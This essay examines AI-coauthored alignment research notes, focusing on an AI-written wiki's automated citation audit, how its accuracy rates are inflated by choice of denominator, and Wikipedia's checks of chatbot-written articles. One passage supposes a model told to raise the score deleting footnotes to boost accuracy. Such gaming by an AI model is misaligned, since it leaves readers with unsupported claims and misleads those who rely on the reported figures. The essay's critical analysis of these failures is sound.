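# How AI-coauthored research notes may change the alignment field's shared knowledge

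## How alignment research is recorded, and where AI now writes it

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, especially systems more capable than today's. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which Arb Research's annual survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, defines as technical work to stop future AI systems from causing large unintended harms. This work includes teaching models to follow instructions, giving them acceptable values, and keeping control of a model that may be working against its developers.

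Alignment researchers have begun to write with the systems they study, language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Some researchers let a model tidy their prose, and others have it write whole reference pages. AI-coauthored text is text whose wording a language model wrote or substantially rewrote, however much a person contributed. Anyone who relies on such text has to worry about whether the citations support the claims beside them, how errors spread from one document to the next, and whether readers can still tell what a person judged for themselves. Alignment researchers have measured little of this in their own literature. Wikipedia editors, auditors of scientific papers and computer scientists who train models on model-written text have measured much more, though their findings apply only in part to alignment research.

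### Where the work appears

Many academic fields keep their record in journals, but alignment keeps much of its record in research notes, meaning drafts, wiki pages and forum posts that no journal has reviewed. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* lists the main public places where researchers write: LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI; the Alignment Forum, its companion site for alignment work; the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement; and arXiv, a server for preprints (papers posted before peer review). *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed work. It acknowledges that this leaves out preprint servers, which are often the first outlet for a result, and LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which are central platforms for parts of the field.

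Companies also publish on their own sites. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes a report on autonomous AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and beat human researchers at one open problem. AI produced the findings in a note like this, regardless of who wrote the text.

How much checking a note gets depends heavily on its popularity, according to the founders of a new journal for the field, who reviewed the existing venues in *An Alignment Journal* in April 2026. They describe traditional journals as slow and often unfamiliar with alignment's problems. Machine learning conferences, they say, rely on a limited and hurried pool of reviewers, and workshops filter poorly. Preprints and forum posts come out fast, and a few get deep scrutiny, but experts seldom review any but the most popular work. In their first announcement of *An Alignment Journal*, the founders also said that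 trends and hype can draw reviewers' attention to the wrong places.

People launching a journal have a reason to find fault with the alternatives, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers early evidence that points the same way. In its pilot, coders looked for markers of good practice in alignment papers and found that none of the papers had independent verification. The papers did best at openly stating their own limitations. The pilot was a trial run for a planned study of at least 30 papers. The new journal, *The Alignment Journal*, introduced its editorial board while it was still taking manuscripts by invitation, and planned to open to all authors in October 2026. Its founders intend to let authors and reviewers use language models freely, while holding them responsible for whatever they submit.

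Counts of this literature differ widely, mostly because they include different things. StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, which anyone can download, holds between 10,000 and 100,000 entries. It draws on selected forum posts, researchers' blogs, single documents and YouTube playlists, so an entry may be anything from a long paper to a talk. Arb Research counts far more narrowly. For its 2025 review, according to the accompanying *Methodology* page, it gathered more than 3,000 candidate links covering one year and kept about 800, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have turned 200 links into fewer than 300. The rest of the fourfold rise comes from a more thorough search, as the group partly acknowledges.

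Such figures can easily be wrong, as an older count shows. *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, from 2022, reported rapid growth on the Alignment Forum over the previous decade and a recent fall in preprints. The fall, which surprised the research team, turned out not to be real, and they corrected their dataset.

### How much of a note the model writes

A language model can contribute to a research note at several stages. The lightest use is finding sources. Arb Research had a model crawl some pages, filter links for relevance and sort them into research agendas. The model's selection had systematic omissions, so people went through the filtered links again by hand. A model used this way writes none of the text, but it affects which papers readers see, and they can't tell from the note that a paper is missing.

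In dictation, a model transcribes the researcher's speech. The words remain the researcher's own, apart from transcription errors, unless the software also edits the sentences. Light editing, such as fixing commas, doesn't change what a note claims, but rewriting a paragraph can turn "I suspect" into "evidence suggests". That presents a guess as a finding, even if nobody intended the change.

When a model drafts from an outline, a person supplies the points and the model writes the sentences. The model usually has to add more, because an outline rarely contains the reasons that connect its points, or all the references. In the most automated case, a person names a topic and the model searches, writes and cites. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher who builds forecasting tools, has made a reference site called the Longterm Wiki this way. According to the Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* profile, it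 maps the organisations, debates and track records of the AI safety field.

Labels are a poor guide to where on this range a text falls. Gooen calls LongtermWiki "fully LLM-generated" (LLM stands for large language model), while a table on the wiki's own *Grokipedia* page describes it as "AI-assisted pipeline, human editorial". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can design and supervise a process in which a model writes every word. But a reader who saw only the second label would probably assume that a human editor reviewed each page.

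### Old drafts, new summaries

Gooen also provides a clear example from the middle of the range. In 2019 he founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that made estimation and forecasting software. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* announced that QURI would stop new research and that Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In 2026 he also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to release a set of unpublished drafts and notes from Google Docs, "using Claude to help organize and summarize". The drafts are mostly fairly old, and the earliest date from 2017, when Gooen joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

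No language model in 2017 could have written a usable research draft, so the thinking in the earliest notes must be a person's. But summarizing a draft means deciding which claims were the main ones and how firmly to state them, and when notes are half-finished, the author often hasn't settled either. Gooen disclosed in one line that Claude helped, but he didn't say whether he checked each summary against its draft or still holds the views in it. Unless readers compare a summary with its draft, they are relying on Claude's interpretation of what Gooen thought some years ago.

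Other writers say more about who is responsible for a post and less about how they used AI. A post previewed below Gooen's announcement on the EA Forum includes the line "Claude helped structure the text. Ideas and mistakes are my own." With this line, the author at least accepts responsibility for the content.

Few other collections come with a description of how their makers built them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes one built by a forum user called Corm, a former quantitative trader new to the field. Corm began with about 350 papers that Claude had found, directly or through existing lists, and gathered some 8,000 more that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it classified with confidence as AI safety. It summarised and tagged each paper and scored it for novelty, applicability and computing needs. The database now has close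 to 4,000 papers. Corm advises against relying heavily on the scores and warns that work outside arXiv is under-represented. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post soon found that it was missing two papers from Transformer Circuits, a site for research on the inner workings of models, and everything from the online journal Distill.

Many more such collections may exist in private. *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, by the technology journalist Casey Newton, traces their popularity to April 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described putting source documents in a folder and having a model extract and organise their contents into a personal wiki that grows as new material is added. Newton built one for his own reporting. Errors in a private wiki can mislead only its owner, unless the owner copies them into something public.

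### Why researchers do it

Cost is the most obvious reason to have AI write reference pages. Gooen estimates that a basic page of the Longterm Wiki costs about $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. The new journal's founders estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries. A wiki page can't replace a paper, because it reports work others have done. But a small field has many organisations, arguments and minor results that nobody will pay a person to write up, and at a few dollars each they can all have a page.

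AI agents could also update reference pages quickly. *The case for an online encyclopedia managed by AI agents* describes pages that would change whenever a major journal or newspaper publishes something relevant. The post also argues that because many people put the same questions to chatbots, often to weak ones, it would be cheaper to have a strong model answer once and share the answer. This is a good argument if the answer is right, but a wrong answer would give everyone the same mistake. The risks the post lists are agents failing to coordinate, runaway bills from edit wars, and the publication of dangerous material, but not bad citations.

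Some of this work would otherwise never be published. Gooen's drafts had sat unpublished for years, and a summary and some organization may make such old documents worth a stranger's time. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* observes that the field's public documents give little insight into the step-by-step process of research. Abandoned notes can preserve some of that process.

AI agents, like people, may now benefit from a shared research record. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AI agents tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the experimenters removed the forum where the agents read one another's findings, the agents' score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. Removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%, while cutting off internet access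 made no detectable difference. Each condition ran only once, so these results are suggestive at best. If they hold up, good notes speed up alignment research, though bad notes could presumably misdirect it.

People who argue for cheap notes tend to leave out the cost of checking them. The journal expects to pay each human reviewer roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Even Refine, an automated reviewing service that its founders rate well above ordinary chatbots, charges $30 to $50 per review. The comparison is rough because papers are longer and harder than wiki pages, but one such review would cost several times as much as writing a basic page.

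### Three ways a citation can fail

Much of that checking concerns references, and some errors in them take much more work to detect than others. The following sentence and the researchers it names are invented for illustration: "Harlow and Singh (2023) found that longer training makes chatbots flatter their users less."

If Harlow and Singh never wrote the paper, the sentence contains an invented citation, often called a hallucinated one, which refers to a work that does not exist. If the paper is real but Harlow wrote it with Sato in 2021, the sentence contains a corrupted reference, which points to a real work but gets its details wrong. If every detail of the reference is correct but Harlow and Singh studied arithmetic mistakes and did not measure flattery, the sentence contains an unsupported citation, because the work does not support the claim the writer cites it for.

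A catalogue search exposes an invented citation. The searcher doesn't need to know the subject, and a program can do most of the job. A corrupted reference takes slightly more care, because the search turns up a near match and someone has to decide whether it is the same work. An unsupported citation passes both tests, so catching it takes a source check, which means opening the paper and looking for the claim. The paper may be long or behind a paywall. It may also only partly support the sentence, for example by finding less flattery in one model out of four, and then the checker has to understand the subject well enough to decide whether that is sufficient.

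The first two failures have already appeared in an alignment reference work written by people. Arb Research states that its team wrote the 2025 review entirely themselves and gave language models one simple, closely supervised task at a time, such as extracting details from papers or final formatting. Even so, a commenter familiar with one of the research programmes in the review reported that three of the programme's listed outputs had correct links but nonexistent titles. A listed critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", appeared to be invented, and its link contained the words "example-critique". A dead-link checker would have caught the critique but missed the three false titles. The commenter recognised those titles as false because the outputs were supposed to be their own team's work, and did not know how many other sections had the same problem.

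Even that reader would have found an unsupported citation harder to spot. Someone who reads a paper before citing it has already checked the source. A model drafting the page may have used the full paper, the abstract or only what it learned in training, and the citation looks the same in each case.

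## A case report: one AI-written wiki's check of its own citations

Ozzie Gooen has tried to automate that source check for the Longterm Wiki, his AI-written reference site on AI safety. A language model compares the wiki's citations with their sources, and anyone can read the verdicts. By the wiki's own count in June 2026, 83% of the citations it had checked were accurate. The same verdicts can also give 57%, 79% or 88%, depending on what counts as accurate and which citations go into the total.

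### What the wiki contains

Gooen built the Longterm Wiki to help people decide where money and effort for AI safety should go. In February 2026 it had 641 pages, according to its home page, and covered 62 risks, 123 approaches and policies, and 99 organisations. The most recently updated pages included a valuation of Anthropic and a 6,800-word model of how much wealth held at Anthropic might go to causes that effective altruists favour. The model's summary gives a risk-adjusted range of $27 billion to $76 billion. A charity deciding whether to raise money now or wait a few years could reasonably care about that range and where it came from.

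Claude writes the pages and also grades them. It rates every page for importance and gives quality scores out of 100. An overview of forecasting organisations scored 70, while a survey of AI tools for managing knowledge scored 48. The score of 48 is a useful warning, but it is still a model's opinion of model-written work. That survey puts the cost of the Longterm Wiki's production process at $4 to $6 a page, close to Gooen's own estimate for a basic page.

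Gooen has warned that Claude estimates many of the wiki's percentages and letter grades, and that one without a citation may well be a guess. Guesses can be useful, but when a page mixes them with reported facts, a reader can't tell whether an uncited 30% came from a report whose footnote went missing or from Claude's general impression. Gooen also suggests having another language model read the wiki and summarise the relevant parts. The summary may then repeat the 30% without mentioning that it had no citation.

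### From footnote to verdict

For each footnote, the software uses a language model to compare the passage that carries it with the cited source. The April 2026 footnote checks used Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models. The model returns a verdict, a confidence percentage and a short explanation. It can find the passage confirmed, partly supported, contradicted, out of date or impossible to verify, for instance because the link is dead. A dashboard counts the verdicts and marks contradicted items for repair.

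Footnote 3 of Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content* is an example of how this works in practice. The passage states that GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, hallucinates (makes things up) about 3% of the time according to recent benchmarks, and that chatbots in general do so 3% to 27% of the time when they summarise documents. On 3 April 2026 Haiku rated the passage "partial", with 85% confidence.

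Haiku found the second claim in the source but not the first. The closest thing there was OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers, which isn't enough to work out either model's error rate. If Haiku's reading is right, the citation supports only half the sentence.

But on the wiki page, the 3% figure belongs to footnote 2. Haiku seems to have checked the whole sentence against the source for footnote 3 and marked the citation down because that source lacked the figure. A person looking at the page would have seen both footnotes and opened both sources.

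Haiku also missed some weaknesses. The range of 3% to 27% is one estimate from Vectara, a startup that ranks chatbots by how often they hallucinate, but the wiki presents it as a general fact about chatbots. Haiku put the two versions side by side, joined by a "but", without explaining the problem. It didn't object to the word "recent" either, although GPT-4 was three years old by then.

Two other footnotes on the same page got the same rating and the same 85% confidence, for different reasons. Footnote 25 concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. In one sentence of its note on the Longterm Wiki passage, Haiku wrote both that the source did not mention GPT-4 making 40% fewer factual errors after this training and that it did. The verdict doesn't show which claim is wrong.

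Footnote 40 cites a study in *JMIR Cancer* as evidence that models hallucinate less when they can look up documents before answering. Haiku flagged the Longterm Wiki's number for the study in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, as wrong. It wrote that the correct number was "likely different" but didn't supply it. If the number is wrong, this is a corrupted reference and worth fixing. Haiku also wrote that the study supports the claim, but that readers might infer a specific amount of improvement. The claim gives no amount, so an editor could ignore this second objection.

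These three footnotes show that a "partial" verdict may mean a real defect, a quibble or a mistake by the checker, and that the confidence figure doesn't help to separate them. Three footnotes from one page are too small a sample to estimate how often Haiku errs.

### What the June audit found

The audit of June 2026 used slightly different labels. The wiki then had 4,935 citations, and a language model had checked 3,490 of them.

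| Verdict | Citations | Share of those checked | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,990 | 57.0% | 40.3% |
| Minor issues | 918 | 26.3% | 18.6% |
| Inaccurate | 284 | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Unsupported | 234 | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Not verifiable | 64 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Not checked | 1,445 | – | 29.3% |

The reported 83% is the sum of the first two rows (2,908) divided by the number of citations checked (3,490). This includes citations with minor issues as accurate. Excluding them from the accurate total lowers the figure to 57%.

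Whether that is fair depends on what the minor issues are. If most resemble the second issue Haiku flagged in footnote 40, it is right to disregard them and 83% is the better number. If most are small errors of fact, such as a wrong year or a finding stated too broadly, more than a quarter of the checked citations need some correction. The combined share of inaccurate and unsupported citations is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to open a source before relying on a page. These made up 518 citations, or about 15% of those checked.

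The unchecked citations also add considerable uncertainty. The share of all the wiki's citations that are accurate or have only minor issues would rise to 88% if every unchecked one met that standard, and fall to 59% if none did. Neither extreme is likely, but the unchecked citations may well differ from the rest, because software has more trouble with sources that are behind paywalls or in awkward formats, and academic papers are often both.

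### How a rate of 70% becomes 96%

Longterm Wiki runs a second check, on structured records instead of footnotes. A record is a single item of data, such as who works at an organisation, what it has published or how much it spent in a year. In April 2026 the wiki's *All Source Checks* dashboard covered 12,300 records and showed an "accuracy rate" of 96%, but the model had confirmed only 8,618 of those records (70%).

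Both numbers are correct. The dashboard prints its formula, which divides the confirmed records by the sum of the confirmed, the wrong and the outdated:

8,618 ÷ (8,618 + 383 + 22) = 96%

That leaves out 3,277 records, more than a quarter of the total. The model could not verify 1,230 of them. The other 2,047 had some issue short of contradiction, like the one behind the "partial" verdict Haiku gave footnote 3. So the footnote audit counted its mildest problems as successes, while the record check excluded such problems from its calculation, which raised the headline figure in both cases.

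The records formula would give 79% for the June audit, counting both inaccurate and unsupported citations as wrong. A source that doesn't mention a claim hasn't contradicted it, so one could instead exclude unsupported citations along with the unverifiable ones, which would give 88%.

A rate calculated this way can rise while the evidence gets worse. By May 2026 the dashboard showed a 98% accuracy rate for the Longterm Wiki records, with 74% of the 10,239 records confirmed. Over the same period, the number of records with dead links rose from 38 to 265. Dead links don't lower the rate because the formula excludes unverifiable records. If a record is wrong and the source that contradicts it goes offline, the model may no longer be able to verify the record, and the rate then goes up slightly.

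The number of contradicted records fell from 383 to 141, and some of that improvement may be real, since Gooen may have corrected many of them. But the set of records also changed. The total shrank by about 2,000, while the list below the totals ran to 14,217 results, nearly 4,000 more than the summary covered. So nobody can tell from the two totals how many records improved and how many were no longer counted.

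The averages also hide large differences between parts of the wiki. One screen of the April dashboard shows 50 verdicts. The model confirmed 11 of the 12 records about divisions of organisations and 12 of the 16 about publications, but only 7 of the 19 about personnel. All six records about the divisions of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, passed. Of six personnel records for Brown University, one passed, two were contradicted, two were partly right and one was unverifiable. The unverifiable one is titled "Brown University @ Brown University", which seems to list the university as its own employee. These 50 neighbouring rows are not a random sample, but a reader who relied on a 96% accuracy rate would have been misled about the personnel records here.

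In a screen from May, the model confirmed all 15 figures for revenue, expenses or net assets. All six "partial" verdicts went to items with a longer description, such as why a person is notable or what an organisation's campaign involved. This suggests that simple figures are easier to confirm than descriptions. Research claims are more like the descriptions, because they come with conditions and a sentence can get every number right and still misstate the finding. The June audit of footnotes is therefore the better guide to how the wiki handles research, even though its headline figure is lower.

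### Pages with nothing to check

Neither check covers claims that have no source. The wiki's risk dashboard, which flags warning signs on each page, marked 470 of 778 pages (60%) as having no citations. If the June audit covered the same pages, its 4,935 citations were spread over the remaining 308, about 16 to a page. At a rate of one serious problem per seven citations, those pages would average two or three serious problems each.

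There is no error rate for the other 470 pages. Some may need few sources, for instance if they mostly define terms or link to other pages. Others presumably contain the percentages and grades that Gooen warned about. Adding a hundred new pages of pure guesswork would not change the audited 83%.

The same gap creates a bad incentive. An editor, or a model told to raise the score, could fix an unsupported citation by finding a better source or correcting the sentence, but deleting only the footnote would be quicker and would raise the score just as well. The reader would be worse off, because the claim would still be unsupported and would no longer have a source to check. There is no evidence that anyone has done this on the wiki, but a wiki that publishes its citation accuracy should also publish the share of its claims that have citations.

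### Testing the checker

Opening one of the sources by hand turns up an error that an automated check could easily miss. The page on reducing hallucinations gives a rate of 58% to 82% for specialised legal AI tools, but Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, reported that range for general-purpose chatbots answering legal questions. The specialised tools look up legal documents before they answer, and *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025) tested them and found that they erred more than 17% of the time. A checker that looked for the numbers and the words "legal" and "hallucinate" would find all of them in the Stanford article, even though the numbers describe different products.

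Errors by the checker can greatly distort the total in either direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly fails 10% of good citations and misses 20% of bad ones. An observed problem rate of 15% would then mean that only about 7% of the citations were bad, and most of the citations it flagged would be good. If the model instead wrongly failed 2% of good citations and missed 30% of bad ones, the same 15% would mean that about 19% were bad. Without knowing the checker's error rates, a reader can't choose between these estimates.

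The usual remedy is to have people recheck a random sample of the verdicts, but no such check is known for the Longterm Wiki. Checking 200 random citations out of the 3,490 would be enough to estimate the true rate of serious problems to within about five percentage points. At ten minutes each, that would take about 33 hours, which a volunteer could manage. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports student editors on Wikipedia, has had staff check AI-written articles by hand.

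Until somebody does this for the wiki, the verdicts rest on one model's reading of another's work. In the April checks, Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, judged pages that a larger Claude model had written. Models with similar training may misread a source in the same way, so the checker could repeat the writer's mistake and mark a false claim as confirmed. A checker from another developer would reduce that risk, though it would make errors of its own.

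The audit is still useful, though much more as a list of citations to recheck than as a measurement of their accuracy. Most reference works, whether written by people or AI, don't publish a verdict on each footnote with the reasoning behind it. Because this wiki does, an outsider can see that the note on footnote 25 contradicts itself.

### How often people get citations wrong

Human authors also cite papers for claims that aren't in them, and researchers have counted how often, mostly in medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), the largest tally, combines 46 studies in which reviewers checked about 32,000 citations against their sources. (The medical literature calls these citations "quotations", although few are word for word.) The citations dated from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all predate the spread of chatbots.

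About 17% of the citations were wrong, and 8% had major errors, where the source did not support the claim or was seriously misrepresented. For example, one early study in the collection found that authors had stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the disorder. The same study also found a minor error, a reference to "42 patients" when the original had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

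Quotation accuracy has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reported a much higher total error rate of 25%, with major errors at 12%. Most of the apparent improvement since then comes from a different denominator, as it does on the wiki.

A paper often cites the same reference more than once. Baethge and Jergas found that 100 references produce an average of 156 citations in the text. If 20 of those citations are wrong, that is 20% of the references but only 13% of the citations. Many older studies reported only the number of references. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, argued for dividing by the number of citations and got a lower error rate than earlier reviews. For their update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of citations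 wherever a study had not given it. When they applied this method to the 28 studies from their first review, the error rate fell from 25% to 17%.

The newer figure may be somewhat too low. Studies that needed an estimated denominator averaged 13% errors, while those that reported enough data to need no estimate averaged 22%. Baethge and Jergas also point out that many reviewers recorded only the first error they found in a citation.

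If only the wiki's "unsupported" citations count as major errors, its major error rate is 6.7%, slightly below medicine's 8%. If its "inaccurate" citations count too, the rate is 15%, nearly twice medicine's. The comparable rate is probably somewhere in between, since an inaccurate citation can be anything from a reversed finding to a wrong date.

The gap is wider when minor errors are included. Of the wiki's checked citations, 41% had at least a minor issue, compared with 17% in medicine. That comparison is less trustworthy because Haiku flagged some issues that a human reviewer would probably have let pass. But the medical standard is stricter in another way, since many of the medical studies count it as an error to cite a secondhand report instead of the original research. Such citations made up about 5% of the total. Footnote 3 would fail by that rule even where Haiku found support for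 it, because its source was repeating Vectara's estimate.

The human studies also had better safeguards. Most used two independent raters, while each of the three footnotes described above was checked once by one model. Seven of the human studies reported how well their raters agreed, and the average was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but Baethge and Jergas note that raters may agree less about minor errors than major ones.

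Even the human error rates vary widely. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study like those they collected could plausibly find an error rate from 5% to 46%, so the wiki's 41% would be within the range for a set of medical papers. Nearly all the papers in these studies had been peer-reviewed, unlike forum posts and wiki pages. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, had somewhat fewer errors. If that reflects better editing, human-written research notes might do worse than medical papers, but these studies rarely included anything so informal. Nobody seems to have made the most relevant comparison, between an AI-written alignment wiki and the forum posts people write on the same subjects.

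So the wiki's audit is a reason for readers to check citations in both AI-written and human-written work, but it is not good evidence that AI-written pages cite far worse. Readers may have more to check on the wiki, though, because a model can produce hundreds of pages in the time a person takes to write one, and the same error rate then means many more errors. Neither the audit nor any of the medical studies measured how often a claim that needed a citation had none.

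### After the maker moves on

Someone has to act on the verdicts to correct the errors, and it is unclear who will. On 19 June 2026, the month of the audit, Gooen announced his move to Google DeepMind, which leaves his nonprofit, QURI, with no full-time employees. According to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the nonprofit has committed funding for at least four years of servers, software upkeep and bookkeeping, and a couple of part-time contractors will stay on.

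The announcement lists which QURI projects will keep running and which will end. Guesstimate and Squiggle Hub, two tools for making estimates, will continue, as will RoastMyPost, which uses language models to evaluate blog posts. The forecasting sites Foretold and Metaforecast will end. The Longterm Wiki is in neither group, perhaps because it was never fully a QURI project. Gooen has described it as something between an official wiki and a personal project. He said he planned to announce it more fully on the EA Forum, but no such announcement appears among his posts there up to the day of the QURI news. He may well keep the wiki going in his spare time, or already have arranged for someone else to, but he hasn't said so in the QURI announcement or in those posts.

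Keeping the wiki's pages current is harder than keeping them online, because the field moves fast. Anthropic's valuation, for example, needs revising whenever the company raises money. By May the dashboard had flagged 28 records as outdated, including a count of 200 million monthly users for one product. Links to sources also break, and readers then can't check the claims that cite them.

Foretold and Metaforecast, for example, had by Gooen's account not been functioning for some time when he announced that QURI would formally end them. Anyone who tries to use a broken forecasting tool will notice that it's broken, but a reference page that is two years out of date still looks normal, and the people most likely to consult it don't know the subject well enough to notice the problem.

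Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a full rewrite. At Gooen's prices, rewriting all 778 pages would cost roughly $2,300 to $4,700 for basic versions and $7,800 to $23,000 for better ones. He said compute budgets had constrained his work at QURI, but a small grant could cover these amounts. But a full rewrite would introduce new errors along with the new facts, so someone would have to rerun the source check, read the verdicts and decide which to believe. In the comments on the announcement, one forum user offered to take over QURI and continue its mission. Gooen replied that there wasn't much to take over, since QURI had no staff, only a simple brand and a small community that knew its history.

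## Wikipedia's source checks and rules on AI-written articles

Wikipedia's verifiability rule, which long predates chatbots, requires that readers can find a claim in the source cited for it. Anyone with access to the source can check this, though a claim that passes can still be false because sources can be wrong. Nobody is known to have checked the Longterm Wiki this way by hand, but people have checked AI-written Wikipedia articles. In August 2025 the English edition began quickly deleting the worst of these articles, and it has since generally banned AI-written article text.

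### What the staff found in 178 articles

The most detailed check comes from Wiki Education, the nonprofit that supports student editors. Its programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, most of them university students writing for a course. According to its January 2026 post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff kept noticing formatting typical of chatbots in participants' articles in early 2025, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily fix style, so the staff wanted to know whether the facts were right.

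Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, listed all 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022. Ross ran them through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Pangram flagged 178, or about 6%. None of the 178 dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the share flagged rose each term after that. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources.

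Only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, contained invented citations, which was fewer than the checkers expected. More than two thirds failed verification because they cited sources that looked relevant but didn't support the claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who repair AI-written text, has found unsupported citations too. One of its examples is the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that an AI-written passage there cited real but off-topic German and French works, and that the French one is about a different creature.

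Newer models don't seem to have solved this. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a panel held that September, at which Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down".

### The missing comparison

Wiki Education read only the articles that Pangram had flagged, so it can't say how many of the other 2,900 would have failed. In a Hacker News thread about the findings (ColinWright, 2026), one commenter objected that unsupported citations had always been rampant on Wikipedia and asked for the baseline rate.

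Others gave examples. On 7 November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT came out, somebody wrote that a podcast's hosts were "from GitHub" and cited an episode that didn't support it. In February 2012 a new user edited an article on American missile defence to say, without a source, that certain interceptors were to be made of tungsten. The commenter who described the case said the claim was nonsense, but it stayed until October 2025.

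The objection does real damage to the two-thirds figure. Wiki Education doesn't state how many sentences had to fail before an article did, and its description suggests that one could be enough. Articles by people would often fail that test too. In the medical studies, about 8% of citations had major errors. If 8% of an article's citations are bad and the errors are independent, the chance that an article with 14 citations has at least one is

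1 − 0.92¹⁴ = 69%

which is about what Wiki Education found in the flagged articles.

But the objection barely weakens the other finding, that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of these articles. The range Baethge and Jergas calculated for a new set of medical papers goes up to 46%. Students probably cite less carefully than medical researchers, but it's hard to believe that most of them would get almost every citation wrong without AI.

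The flagged articles may also be unusually bad examples of AI-coauthored text, because Pangram responds to wording. It would flag a chatbot's draft that a student pasted unread, but it might well not flag the draft if the student had opened each source and rewritten the sentences. The results are therefore good evidence about pasted text but much weaker evidence about text that a careful person wrote with a model's help, which is what many alignment researchers would say they produce.

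A better study would have mixed flagged and unflagged articles from the same courses, without telling the readers which were which. Adding 50 unflagged articles would have increased the work by a little over a quarter.

*Proposed tagging system for AI involvement* (Bayer, 2026), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, summarises a small trial with a comparison group. In the trial, by Corrale de Matos and colleagues, 36 audiology students in Brazil edited Wikipedia, half with ChatGPT and half without it. Twenty expert reviewers rated 15 texts from each group on a four-point scale, without knowing which group the texts came from. Language scores rose by 0.68 with ChatGPT and 0.28 without it. Scores for content and references did not differ significantly between the groups, although reference scores tended to be lower in the ChatGPT group.

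A comparison of 15 texts per side could easily miss a moderate difference, which weakens a commenter's claim on the column that the result was a win for ChatGPT because the language improved and nothing else got worse. The questions on references also covered only how much of the text had citations and how reliable the sources were, so a citation to a good journal would score well on both even if the cited paper didn't support the claim.

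Better evidence may come from Francesco Salvi and Manoel Horta Ribeiro at Princeton University and Robert Cummings at the University of Mississippi, who are working with Ross. They treat the student programme as a natural experiment because students did much the same assignment before and after ChatGPT appeared, and Wiki Education did little to influence how they used it until 2025. According to Wiki Education's *2026–27 Annual Plan* (2026), the team presented preliminary results at Wiki Workshop 2026 and has started a second project to find better measures of article quality. They do not seem to have published a full paper yet.

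### Why checking costs more than writing

Wiki Education concluded that its staff had spent far more time on these AI-written articles than the students probably spent creating them. It also thinks its staff would take less time to research and write an article themselves than to verify an AI-written one.

That is plausible, because people who write from a source know where each claim came from, while a checker has to search the source for it. The checker can stop once they find the claim, but has to read the whole source to be sure it isn't there. The worst articles have the most claims that are missing from their sources.

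The organisation hasn't published the cost of its month of reading, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. It spent $557,000 in the first quarter of its 2025–26 financial year. Half of one month's share is about $93,000, or roughly $520 for each of the 178 articles. The true cost is probably lower, because the $557,000 covers more than salaries and the staff may have had other work that month. But even a quarter of $520 would be more than twenty times the $3 to $6 that Gooen pays for a basic wiki page.

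After the month of reading, staff moved recent articles back to the students' private drafts, cut others down to short stubs, and proposed the worst for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors removed the deletion notices from several articles that the staff considered entirely hallucinated. Those editors may have had their reasons, but an article with real references looks fine to anyone who doesn't open them.

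Students add too many references for anyone to check them all this way. Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* reports that students added 49,500 references that term, and its *Reflections on Spring 2026* (2026) reports over 50,000 more for the next. At ten minutes each, checking the fall references alone would take 8,250 hours, or about four people working full time for a year. Wiki Education therefore uses Pangram to decide which text to check first.

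### What changed from autumn 2025

At the start of the autumn 2025 term, Wiki Education began to intervene while students were still writing. In a new mandatory training module, it tells students never to paste a chatbot's output into Wikipedia. Pangram scans their edits almost as they make them, including edits to practice pages and drafts, and a flag triggers an automatic email to the student. If the flagged text is in a live article, staff remove it.

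A student can still have the text restored. In the first term, the instructor had to attest that it was accurate and find the specific facts in the cited sources. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update from July, describes a stricter procedure in which students confirm each claim themselves and quote the source paragraph they summarised. Text that passes can stay even if Pangram flagged it.

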